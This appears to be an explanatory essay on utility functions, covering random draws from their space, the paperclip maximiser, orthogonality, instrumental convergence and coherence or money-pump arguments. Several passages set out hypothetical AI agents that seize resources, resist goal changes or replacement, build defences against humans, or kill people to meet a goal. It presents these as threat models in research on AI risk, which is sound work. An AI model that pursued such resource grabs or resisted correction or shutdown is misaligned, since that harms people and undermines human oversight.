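# The space of possible utility functions and what random samples of it resemble

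## Utility functions, outcomes and what it takes to draw one at random

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. Economists use utility functions to describe consumers, philosophers use them to define rational choice, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use them to describe what a machine is trying to bring about. Any collection of outcomes has a great many possible utility functions, one for each way of assigning the numbers. Together they form a mathematical space in which each function is a point. Most writing on the subject deals with only a handful of these functions. A smaller literature covers the rest, and in particular what an agent would do if its utility function were chosen at random.

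In April 2022, rank-biserial, a commenter on LessWrong, an internet forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, responded to a list of assumptions in a thread about the case for pessimism. One assumption was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a human's, would by default end up with nothing resembling human values. In a comment collected in *All of rank-biserial's Comments + Replies*, rank-biserial called this point weak, arguing that people who try to picture a random utility function think of ones they already know, such as maximising paperclips, minimising prediction error or maximising a company's profit. The commenter blamed the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. On this view, nobody knows whether a random sample from the space would look anything like the familiar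 cases.

The objection is a good one, but it is hard to assess without clear definitions of "utility function" and "random", and both terms are less specific than they seem.

### Outcomes, policies and expected utility

Suppose a courier has to get a parcel across a bay. Exactly one of three outcomes will occur: the parcel arrives on time, it arrives late, or it is lost. One possible utility function assigns these outcomes the numbers 10, 4 and 0. If the courier goes by road, the parcel is equally likely to be on time or late. If the courier takes the ferry in clear weather, the parcel is on time with probability 0.8 and lost with probability 0.2.

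The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For the road this is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and for the ferry it is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. An expected utility maximiser picks the option with the highest expected utility, so this courier takes the ferry.

A policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation. Suppose that in a storm the ferry's chance of arriving on time drops to 0.3, with a 0.7 chance of losing the parcel, while the road is unaffected. The ferry's expected utility in a storm is then only 3. With two kinds of weather and two ways to travel, the courier has four possible policies. If one day in four is stormy, always taking the road has an expected utility of 7, always taking the ferry has 6.75, taking the road in clear weather and the ferry in storms has 6, and taking the ferry in clear weather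 and the road in storms has 7.75, which makes it the best policy.

The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. Raising the value of a late parcel from 4 to 8 leaves the ranking of the three outcomes unchanged, but the road now scores 9 against the ferry's 8, so the courier switches to the road.

A utility function alone does not determine what an agent does, because the agent also needs probabilities. Two couriers with identical utilities may well choose different routes if they disagree about how reliable the ferry is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that the formalism leaves the meaning of these probabilities open; they may be objective chances or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants.

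### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

So far the numbers have come from nowhere. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that one can recover them from an agent's preferences, provided that the preferences satisfy four axioms. The preferences in question are preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability attached to each (the road is one lottery and the ferry another). The axioms are these:

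1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between B and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p.
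4. Independence: the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a p chance of A to a p chance of B, where the remaining 1 − p leads to the same third lottery C in both cases. This holds for every C and every p above zero.

For any agent whose preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility.

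In the courier's case, the construction starts by assigning 1 to the best outcome, arrival on time, and 0 to the worst, a lost parcel. By continuity, there is some gamble between these two that the courier finds exactly as good as a late parcel. If that gamble is a 0.4 chance of arrival on time and a 0.6 chance of loss, the utility of a late parcel is 0.4. By independence, this gamble can replace "late" wherever it occurs. The road, half on time and half late, then becomes a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative. The ferry gives a 0.8 chance of the best outcome. Every lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and the agent chooses the lottery with the greater chance.

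The choice of 1 and 0 as the end points was arbitrary, because the theorem fixes utilities only up to their scale and zero point, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperatures. Doubling the courier's original numbers and adding 30 turns them into 50, 38 and 30. The road then scores 44 and the ferry 46, and the courier makes the same choice as before. The ratio between differences also stays the same. On either scale, the step from late to on time is one and a half times the step from lost to late.

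The theorem matters for random functions because it doesn't restrict which outcome gets which number. Any assignment of numbers to outcomes yields preferences that satisfy the four axioms, because averages of real numbers can always be put in order and respond smoothly to changes in probability. A courier who gives 10 to a lost parcel, 1 to a late one and 0 to one that arrives on time is as rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense as the first courier. In clear weather this courier also takes the ferry, because the parcel could be lost that way but not by road. The two behave differently only in a storm, when the first goes by road and the second still chooses the ferry.

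The theorem also applies only to agents that satisfy the axioms, and it doesn't show that a given person or machine does. Coherence arguments are meant to provide a reason to think that it does. According to these arguments, an agent whose choices fit no utility function can be led into a sure loss, so a capable agent would come to avoid such choices. In the 2022 thread, Rob Bensinger replied to the remark about random samples by saying that coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behaviour. "Goal-directed" is an informal term with a disputed definition, but it roughly describes an agent that acts as if it is aiming at some result in the world and adapts when something blocks the way.

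rank-biserial answered by endorsing a comment of the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who thought it likely on balance that a superintelligent system would care about things but held that this depends on how its makers build it. A superintelligent expert system, for instance, might not be well described as caring about anything. Bensinger objected that this was a different position from the original one. He had taken the first comment to mean that talk of utility functions has no predictive power, because some function fits any sequence of actions, and that paperclip maximisers worry people only because they make a vivid story. He was right that the two claims are separate. One can hold that an advanced machine will probably pursue goals and still doubt that anybody's mental picture of a random goal is representative.

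*What are we assuming about utility functions?* also distinguishes the hypothesis that the first AGI will behave as if it maximises some utility function from the hypothesis that AI systems will do so more and more as their abilities rise well beyond the human level. Someone may accept the second and reject the first. Neither hypothesis gives any information about which utility function it will be.

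### How large the space is

Three outcomes can be ranked from best to worst in six ways without ties. N outcomes have N! such rankings, where N! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to N. Ten outcomes have 3,628,800 rankings without ties, or 102,247,563 if ties are allowed.

Ten is also a very small number of outcomes. The real world is far more complex than a panel of ten light switches, each on or off, but even that panel has 1,024 possible states, and the number of strict rankings of those states has 2,640 digits.

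Each ranking also contains infinitely many utility functions, because the distances between the numbers can vary without changing the order. Setting the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0 fixes the scale and zero point, leaving N − 2 numbers that can take any value in between. In the courier example, the only free number is the value of a late parcel, and as the change from 4 to 8 showed, it can determine the route.

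### States, histories and actions

The size of the space also depends on what counts as an outcome, which varies across the literature. An outcome may be a state (a snapshot of the world at one moment), a history (everything that happens from beginning to end), or a history together with a record of what the agent did at each step.

A function of the state at the end of the courier's day can depend on whether the parcel is at the right door, but not on whether somebody opened it on the way and resealed it without a trace. A function of histories can depend on both. Suppose the parcel falls off the ferry, and the model of the world records only where the parcel is at each moment. The histories are then the same whether the courier threw it overboard or a gust of wind took it, and only a function that also takes the agent's actions as input can value the two cases differently.

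Each kind of function includes the one before it as a special case, since a function of histories may depend only on the last state, and a function of histories with actions need not depend on the actions. A common intermediate kind is the reward function, which assigns a number to each time step. These numbers are added up over the history, usually with later ones discounted. Even a reward function that depends only on the current state gives values to whole histories, but only values that can be written as a sum of this form.

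The number of values a utility function assigns depends heavily on its domain. In a world with ten states that runs for five moments, where any state can follow any other, a function of states assigns ten values and a function of histories assigns 10⁵ = 100,000. If the agent chooses among three actions between each moment and the next, it can make its four choices in 3⁴ = 81 ways, so a function of histories with actions assigns 8,100,000 values. There is no reason to expect an agent that maximises a random function of states to behave like one that maximises a random function of histories with actions. Histories with actions are also the domain on which it is easiest to find a function that fits any given behaviour.

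### What "random" requires

A random draw requires a probability distribution, which fixes how likely each possible result is, although in ordinary speech "random" often means only that nobody has settled the matter. No distribution over all the real numbers is even, in the sense of favouring no number over any other. An even distribution would give the same probability to every interval of length one. The number line divides into infinitely many such intervals, and their probabilities must add up to one. They would instead add up to infinity if the shared probability were above zero, and to zero if it were zero.

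Confining the numbers to the range from 0 to 1 avoids this problem. For a single agent with finitely many outcomes, this excludes no preferences, because the theorem allows any utility function to be rescaled to fit. But we still have to choose how to spread the probability within the range. Suppose the courier from the earlier example values an on-time parcel at 1 and a lost one at 0. In clear weather, the road is then better than the ferry when a late parcel is worth more than 0.6. If the value of a late parcel is spread evenly between 0 and 1, 40% of such couriers take the road. If it is the square of a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 22.5% do. Picking a random square raises the same difficulty, because spreading the side lengths evenly spreads the areas unevenly, and there is no better reason to call one method random than the other.

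How we describe the outcomes matters in a similar way. If each of the courier's three outcomes gets its own random number from the same distribution, lateness has a one in three chance of ranking highest. If we describe the same world more finely, with separate outcomes for a parcel that is an hour late, a day late and a week late, there are five outcomes, and the chance that some kind of lateness ranks highest rises to three in five.

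This affects every argument of the form "most utility functions lead to X, so a random one probably leads to X". The inference is sound only if the random draw weights utility functions the same way as the count behind "most". This matters particularly for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. If the claim is about most goals, it needs a measure of "most", and a different measure may give a different answer.

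Three ways of drawing a random utility function have received the most attention. The simplest gives each outcome an independent random value. If the courier's three utilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, exactly half of couriers take the road in clear weather. This is because replacing every utility with one minus itself reverses each courier's preference between the road and the ferry but leaves the distribution unchanged. Drawing utilities this way therefore produces no common tendency in a single choice between two lotteries.

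The second source is a short program drawn at random. Arbital's *Random utility function*, an entry on a reference site about mathematics and AI, starts from programs that take a description of an outcome and return a number. It suggests drawing one from the universal prior, a distribution under which each additional bit in a program's shortest description halves its probability. This is very different from an independent draw. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ (a 31-digit number) descriptions shorter than 100 bits, whereas the number of possible rankings of the states of ten switches has 2,640 digits. Nearly all of those rankings therefore have no short description, and the program draw hardly ever selects them.

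Arbital also claims that the best attainable outcome for a utility function drawn this way would, with very high probability, be morally equivalent to a universe of paperclips. This claim is about the outcome's value. It would be true whether the agent covered the planet in factories or reached its optimum by sitting still, but only the first agent would behave like a paperclip maximiser. The commenter's doubt about familiar examples applies to both behaviour and value, and the two need separate answers.

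The third source is training, in which developers adjust a system step by step until it scores well on some measure, without ever writing down a utility function. If the finished system behaves as though it has one, that function depends on the data, the method, the developers' aims and chance events in the particular run. Repeated runs would produce some functions more often than others, so there is a distribution, but no one has a formula for it. To learn which functions are common, researchers have to train systems and measure their preferences.

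## The paperclip maximiser and what is special about it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used paperclips in two examples in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a short paper on superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He wrote that such a machine need not have human motives. Its only goal might be to serve humanity, or it might be something "completely arbitrary", such as manufacturing as many paperclips as possible, in which case the machine would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later, when discussing risks, he described a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing the goal system. Their machine's top goal is paperclips, and it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

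It is less clear who thought of the example. The revision history of *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on AI safety, gives different origins. One version traced the idea to conversations around 2003 between Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI. A later version cites a message by Yudkowsky to the Extropians, a mailing list for futurists. An old exchange on another mailing list, *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, already contains the main idea. One correspondent supposed that a machine which thought about what paperclips are for might switch from metal to plastic, move on to report covers and end up making magnetic media. The reply was that none of this matters to a mind that only wants paperclips.

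Yudkowsky later complained that people had misunderstood the example. According to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, many readers pictured an AI that someone had told to make paperclips, and concluded that we must be careful what we ask for. Researchers call that an outer alignment failure, in which the developers specify the wrong goal. Yudkowsky says he meant an inner alignment failure, in which the developers specify some other goal but the machine's internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to a human. In this version, the "paperclips" are molecular squiggles.

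The squiggles are tiny because, if every item scores one point whatever its size, the agent makes each as small as it can while it still counts. An ordinary clip with a gram of iron contains about 10²² atoms, enough for 10¹⁹ squiggles of a thousand atoms each. Bostrom's second passage does give the popular reading some support, though, because it is about programmers who design a goal badly.

### What the example was meant to prove

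Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, named the underlying claim the orthogonality thesis. It holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, where a final goal is one the agent wants for its own sake. Because the thesis is about what is possible, a single conceivable example can support it. A silly example works better than a dignified one, because nobody suspects that a wise mind would come to value paperclips on reflection. LessWrong's entry similarly explains the choice of paperclips by saying that they carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, and that nobody is likely to build such a machine.

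The paperclip maximiser is a single example, so it can't show how common such goals are. Bostrom's 2003 paper describes both a paperclip machine and one whose only goal is to serve humanity, and presents them as possibilities without saying that either is typical. The 2012 paper makes a claim about many goals, the instrumental convergence thesis, which other researchers have since tried to prove for goals drawn at random. But that thesis concerns the means that agents would seek, and doesn't establish what most final goals are like.

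A summary of the case for AI risk published by Econlib (2016) gives a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, in which intelligence can be directed toward "any compact goal". A compact goal is one with a short description, and the example of the ten light switches showed that very few rankings have one. This restriction doesn't weaken the argument that a clever machine could be indifferent to us, but it does mean that the goals people discuss in connection with the thesis come from an unusual part of the space.

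### Five features of the paperclip goal

In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defines the utility function as linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. A hundred clips that each last a year are therefore worth the same as one clip that lasts a hundred years.

This function has five features that are easy to miss. It scores the world rather than the agent's own acts, so a clip from a rival's factory counts in full. More clips are always better. The score adds up over all places and times, so a clip on Mars in a million years counts as much as one on a desk today. Nothing but clips affects the score, and the whole function can be stated in one sentence.

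Because the function is linear as well as unlimited, the agent also takes enormous gambles. Given a choice between a guaranteed million clips and a 50% chance of 2.1 million with a 50% chance of none, it gambles, because the expected number is 1.05 million. An agent whose utility is the square root of the number of clips also wants more without end, but it declines the gamble, because the guaranteed million has a utility of 1,000 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 725.

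Even the published wordings describe different goals. In Bostrom's 2003 wording, the goal is the number of clips manufactured, so an agent could score repeatedly by bending a piece of wire into a clip, straightening it and bending it again. It would want more bending machines but hardly any more wire. Under Yudkowsky's definition, straightening a clip is a loss, so the agent keeps every clip and needs new metal for the next. In LessWrong's entry, the goal is the number of squiggles in the machine's collection, so taking one from somebody else is as good as making one.

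### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose the agent's utility reaches its maximum at 100 clips, and the 101st adds nothing. If it could be certain of its count, it would make 100 and then have no preference about anything. It might switch itself off or fill the oceans with sand, since its utility function ranks neither above the other.

The usual reply is that a capable agent is never quite certain that it has met its target. Bostrom made this point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* about a machine whose target is a million paperclips. Suppose each clip has a 1% chance of being defective, and the agent scores 1 if at least 100 clips are sound and 0 otherwise. With exactly 100 clips it succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 105 it succeeds 99.93% of the time, and with 110 it fails less than once in fifty million. More clips would then barely help, but a sensor may still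 be faulty, or a memory false. As long as using another tonne of matter would reduce any such doubt at all, the agent does better to use it.

This reply depends on both the agent's uncertainty and its indifference to everything else. If each clip beyond the hundredth reduced the agent's utility by one millionth of the value of success, it would stop at 109. Similarly, a small penalty for each check would make the agent stop checking once its remaining doubt was smaller than the penalty.

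Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they discuss the hope that an AI could have a goal that can be satisfied. They imagine a superintelligence that cares only about painting one particular car red. They write that it could probably still use spare energy to make extra sure the car was red and to build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

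They also argue that an AI with many goals would be insatiable if just one of them had no limit. A person's need for oxygen has a limit, but the wish to make the world better may have none, and someone with both is insatiable overall. The argument holds if using the remaining resources doesn't set back the AI's other goals. If it does, the outcome depends on how the goals are weighted, and the AI will keep using more only as long as the unlimited goal gains more from each extra tonne than the others lose.

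A goal that can be completed may also lead to extreme actions. LessWrong's entry gives the example of an AI that has to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. One proof or disproof would finish the task, but the AI might convert all available mass into processors to find it. Another example in the entry is an AI that has to eliminate cancer. It could immediately reach zero cases, the best possible result, by vaporising all humans.

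A deadline has a different effect from a cap. Suppose more clips are always better again, but only those made before midnight count. The agent has eight hours and a machine that makes 1,000 clips an hour. If it stopped production for five hours to build a second machine, it would make 6,000 clips in the remaining three hours. It can make 8,000 with the first machine alone, so it doesn't expand. If the deadline were thirty days away and the work went on round the clock, expanding would yield 1,430,000 clips against 720,000. The shorter the time, the fewer expansions are worthwhile, and a short deadline rules out anything that would take years, such as settling other planets. At midnight the total is final, and later checking can't improve it. But the deadline protects us only from plans that need more time than the agent has, so an agent that could seize every steelworks on Earth well before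 midnight would still do so.

Another function counts only the clips that the agent makes with its own hand. The original maximiser would switch itself off to make room for a faster successor, because the successor's clips count just as much. An agent with this function would refuse, and it would have no reason to build factories or hire anybody. At one clip a second, it would make about 31.6 million clips a year. With a gram of wire per clip, that takes about 32 tonnes of metal, far less than a single steelworks produces in a year. The agent would still seek a long life, spare parts and a faster hand, and it might well fight anyone who threatened them. How far it would go also depends on what counts as its hand, since most of the original maximiser's behaviour would return if the agent could attach a thousand new arms to itself and count their clips.

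Penalising side effects also changes the goal, because the agent is no longer indifferent to everything except paperclips. Suppose that n clips earn n points and that the disturbance from making them loses n²/1,000 points. The penalty grows faster than the number of clips because the easily reached metal runs out first. The total, n − n²/1,000, is highest at 500 clips, so the agent stops there. With half the penalty, it would stop at 1,000. It is hard to define what counts as a disturbance. An agent that compares the world with how it was at the start has a reason to stop trees growing and people moving house. Comparing the world with what would have happened without the agent removes that reason, but somebody has to work out what would have happened.

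### Prediction error and profit

The other two familiar goals that rank-biserial named, minimising prediction error and maximising profit, lead to quite different behaviour. An agent that minimises its own prediction error can reach its target, an error of zero, which means that its expectations match its observations. It can do very well by sitting in a dark, silent room where nothing happens. Critics have long used this dark-room problem against the theory that brains minimise prediction error. The agent would want ever more things to predict only if it earned a point for each correct prediction.

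Profit adds up over time and has no obvious ceiling, which brings it closer to paperclips. But it's a relation between a company and other people, and the agent's best behaviour depends on how the utility function defines it. If profit means the figure in the accounts, the agent can type in the largest figure the software can store, which is about 92 quadrillion dollars if cents are stored as a signed 64-bit whole number. After that, it only has to guard the computer. If profit means purchasing power, the agent needs customers, suppliers and a working currency, so it would ruin itself by converting the planet into factories. It would still be indifferent to any damage it didn't have to pay for.

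### Which examples come to mind

People do not think of these examples at random. The availability heuristic, which rank-biserial blamed, comes from a 1973 article, *Availability*, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In one study they asked 152 participants whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 participants judged first place more common for most of the letters, while 47 favoured third place. The median estimate for each letter was that it comes first twice as often as third. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people search for words by their first letter, so words that begin with K are easier to find than words with K in third place.

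Tversky and Kahneman had picked difficult letters. Only eight consonants are more common in third place than in first, and they used five of them. A person who relied on ease of recall would have been right about most of the alphabet. The heuristic is often a good guide, but it fails when something other than frequency makes instances easy to recall.

Fame is one such thing, and another study in the same article tested its effect. Participants heard lists of 39 names, with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 participants asked whether the list held more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Others wrote down the names they remembered, on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

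The paperclip maximiser is famous, so the charge of availability bias is plausible. But no published study seems to have tested for this bias in judgements about utility functions, and the test would be hard to design. Tversky and Kahneman could check answers about letter frequency against actual counts, whereas the correct answer about utility functions depends on the probability distribution.

Some of the skew doesn't depend on psychology. A utility function has to be short enough for one person to describe to another before it can serve as an example, so even people with perfectly unbiased memories would only have examples with compact goals. Nobody could describe in conversation a function that assigns unrelated numbers to a billion histories, or say what an agent with that function would do.

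### The defence: worthless outcomes

Those who use the example can answer that its vivid details are harmless, because "paperclips" stands for every outcome that is worthless to us, a class that may include the optima of most random functions. LessWrong's entry defines the squiggle maximiser as an AI that values something humans would consider almost worthless. House-sized squiggles or an endless supply of mechanical clocks would illustrate this as well as molecular squiggles do.

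Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this reading. In the book, they expect a superintelligence to have complicated preferences, rather than a simple goal, and think these would be practically impossible to predict and very unlikely to match ours. The supplement's *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that so many different goals would end badly because "flourishing people aren't the most efficient solution to the overwhelming majority of problems," so people would flourish only if the machine cared about exactly that.

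Yudkowsky and Soares extend the point to goals close to ours. A machine that shared every human value except the liking for novelty would steer towards repeating the same best day for ever. A machine with something like curiosity and a taste for conservation might pursue its curiosity without any consciousness and keep a version of humanity edited to suit it. A machine with a slight concern for people getting what they want might decide that all life forms count nearly equally as people, and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares say that these are illustrations, not predictions.

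In their supplement, they also claim that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is hard or impossible to satisfy. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. If an AI has 500 preferences and each independently has a 1% chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one is insatiable is 99.3%. But the same calculation applies to preferences that would restrain the AI. If each of the 500 has a 1% chance of being a dislike of disturbing other creatures, the AI almost certainly has at least one of those too.

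Yudkowsky and Soares think the two cases differ. Any preference that can never be fully satisfied is enough to make the machine take resources, whereas a preference that protects us has to be right in detail and survive the influence of all the machine's other preferences. They call this their top guess. The argument is plausible for a preference meant to give people good lives, which can go wrong in many ways. It is weaker for a preference that only keeps the machine from expanding, since a crude dislike of disturbance could do that even if it were useless for anything else.

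The defence is therefore stronger about value than about behaviour. A universe of squiggles and a universe of clocks may well be equally worthless, so it doesn't matter which we imagine. But a machine harms us only if its best plan takes something we need or treats us as a threat. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a machine content with a few solar systems would probably start with the Earth, because that is where it would be. This argument applies to agents that want a lot of matter. It applies much less to the agent that sits in its dark room or the one that bends 32 tonnes of wire a year, although what these two want is worth no more to us than a galaxy of paperclips.

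## A traveller who pays to go in circles

We know the paperclip maximiser's utility function because it is stated in the example. More often we see only what an agent does, and have to ask whether any utility function fits. The best-known behaviour that seems to fit none is a journey in a circle. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo discusses a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to get back to San Francisco. The traveller ends up in the same city with $150 less than if they had stayed there.

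Suppose each city has a fixed value to the traveller in dollars, counting everything that being there makes possible later. Paying $50 to leave San Francisco for San Jose makes sense only if San Jose is worth at least $50 more. By the same reasoning, Berkeley is worth at least $50 more than San Jose, and San Francisco at least $50 more than Berkeley. Together, these imply that San Francisco is worth at least $150 more than itself. No values for the three cities can satisfy this, so the traveller appears to violate transitivity.

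A money pump is a series of trades, each of which the agent accepts, that ends in a certain loss. In *Rationality in Economics*, the economist Peter Hammond credits the argument to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes and points out that it assumes the payments don't shrink too quickly. A traveller who pays $50 for the first leg and half the previous fare for each later leg never loses more than $100, however many laps follow. The argument also assumes that the traveller doesn't become less willing to pay as the money runs out.

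Someone with circular preferences can lose out without being swindled. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019), Yudkowsky describes swapping slices of pizza until he has his original slice back and is a penny poorer. He calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy does strictly better. The Arbital version adds that circular preferences can waste time that nobody else gains, and cites the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's remark that someone whose preferences among Bay Area cities are circular will spend a lot of time in taxis.

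### Would optimisation remove the loss?

Yudkowsky bases a prediction about powerful machines on such cases, in a passage that Ngo quotes. He argues that incoherent choices correspond to behaviour that is destructive or worse than some easily found alternative. Optimisation strong and general enough to eliminate such behaviour reliably will therefore also eliminate any incoherence obvious enough for people to foresee. Other things being equal, we should not expect to be able to name in advance any violation of coherence that the finished agent will commit. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* describes a family of mathematical results that support this argument.

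In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales examines a stronger version of the argument, in which AGI will behave as if it maximised expected utility. He rejects all three of its premises: that anyone who violates any of the axioms is vulnerable to a money pump, that AGI will not be open to money pumps, and that knowing AGI acts as if it maximised expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

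Bales finds money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence in the literature, but none for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might refuse every gamble involving some dreaded outcome, however good the odds. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of that outcome, and the same to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. This may be foolish, but the agent gets some reduction in risk for its penny, so it does not suffer a certain loss.

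Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) also disputes the case for completeness. Suppose a traveller has no preference between a week in Berkeley and a week in San Jose, and none between San Jose and a week in Berkeley with a $50 fine. Two swaps would then take the traveller from Berkeley to Berkeley with a fine. The traveller can avoid this by remembering past options and refusing the fined week after giving up the one without a fine. Hammond sees this need for memory as a problem, because the right choice may depend on options that lapsed long ago, but it is less of a problem for a machine that keeps good records.

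Bales rejects the premise that AGI will avoid money pumps, because complete immunity probably isn't worth the effort. A money pump run by an adversary does harm only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can supply the trades. That person could often use fraud or threats instead, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against those. The agent could put the effort of removing violations into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets better. Exact maximisation also takes an impossible amount of computation if the agent's model of the world is detailed.

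Bales points to company boards as successful institutions with circular preferences. If, on a board of three, Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then the majority's preferences are circular even though each member's are consistent. Companies keep voting this way under fierce competition, so the danger of circular preferences is presumably small or the benefits of voting outweigh it.

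These points count against perfect immunity more than against Yudkowsky's prediction, which is about violations that people could foresee. For example, a delivery firm would soon notice a van that drove round the bay all day. Bales accepts the weaker claim that pressure towards competence brings a system closer to being an expected utility maximiser than it would otherwise be, especially in situations it is likely to encounter.

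### A traveller who likes the round trip

People often pay to go somewhere and come home, so we may have been wrong to assume that the traveller lost something. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a passenger who wanted exactly that trip. If our traveller values a completed loop at $200 and doesn't otherwise care which city to be in, the same behaviour yields a net gain of $50 rather than a sure loss.

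Bales argues that an agent can pay to end up with the item it started with, and not lose out, if its values depend on time. His agent trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. The agent is consistent if it prefers to have a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3.

Suppose the traveller earns a bonus for being in San Jose after one hour, in Berkeley after two and in San Francisco after three. With bonuses of $60, each leg gains $10 and the loop gains $30. But a traveller who stays in San Francisco the whole time collects the last $60 bonus without paying any fares. A traveller who plans ahead would therefore choose the loop only if each bonus exceeds $75. With bonuses of $80, the loop yields $90, against $80 for staying put.

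Beliefs can explain the same behaviour as values. A traveller who cares only about money would pay for the loop if convinced that one circuit in ten wins a prize of $2,000, because the expected prize of $200 exceeds the $150 in fares.

The same trick works outside travel. Rohin Shah has a construction that finds a utility function for any behaviour. Bales concludes that the claim that AGI will maximise expected utility rules out no behaviour on its own, so he rejects the premise that it would help with prediction.

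### Ngo's two definitions of coherent behaviour

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to preferences at a single time, among outcomes when only one can occur. Most of the choices they cover are hypothetical. Yudkowsky's prediction is about the behaviour we observe over time, so it needs an additional definition of coherence. Ngo tried two such definitions.

In his first definition, the outcomes are states of the whole world. Behaviour is coherent if we can give each state a fixed value such that the agent always chooses the action with the highest expected total. A state's total is its own value plus the expected value of the best course of action from there. Past events count only as evidence about the present and the future. If we treat the three cities as the states, and the traveller could have stayed in any of them, the loop is incoherent because San Francisco would again have to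 be worth $150 more than itself.

The other definition treats whole histories as the outcomes. No observed behaviour is incoherent under this definition, because some utility function always gives the highest value to exactly those histories in which the agent chose as it did. Yudkowsky uses circular travel as an example of incoherence, so Ngo inferred that Yudkowsky could not mean this definition. But no coherence theorem requires an agent to value states, and Ngo knew of no compelling argument that highly optimised agents will do so. He also raised three objections to the definition in terms of states.

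One objection is that an agent's utility function may change. Blackmail or brain damage can alter what a person wants, and the person may then go in a loop without being inconsistent at any given moment. Hammond discusses the old example of Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens and sail on, but would want to steer towards them once he heard them. He treats Odysseus before and after as two players with different tastes. Ngo gives this objection little weight for advanced AI, because the better an agent is at carrying out its utility function, the more it stands to lose from a change. An agent that foresees a change could also make a bargain with its later self.

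He thinks the more important objection is that the definition excludes reasonable goals. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. It may be impossible to tell from any single state whether this has happened, because the records for some years may be missing or forged. Shah suggested to Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song, and who wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. We could add a reliable tally of past years to the description of each state, but the goal would then still depend on history through the tally.

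Ngo considers the reply that, if the fundamental laws of physics are reversible, the exact present state of the universe determines in principle whether anyone read the book in a given year. He answers that expectations about AI should not depend on such low-level features of physics. He adds that if the reply did work, preferences over states would have all the problems of preferences over histories.

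His remaining objection is that nobody ever returns to the same state. The traveller comes back to San Francisco a little older and with new memories, so the last leg leads to a new outcome, which can have as high a value as we like. Even under the definition in terms of states, then, nobody counts as inconsistent unless we decide to ignore such differences. We often do ignore them. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we think they are inconsistent, even though they now remember refusing the first offer. But the axioms allow an agent to care enormously about that memory, or about the pattern of static on a television.

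Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and to use goal-directedness, which is openly subjective, instead. He later added a note at the top of the post saying that he was no longer confident that the two definitions were useful, though he still agreed with the general argument. His doubt doesn't affect the objection about returning to the same state, because that objection would apply to any definition that lets us describe outcomes in unlimited detail.

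### How finely to divide outcomes

Philosophers discussed this problem well before the debate about AI. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) reviews the discussion, which goes back to John Broome's book *Weighing Goods* (1991). Broome's character Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because choosing home over the mountains would be cowardly.

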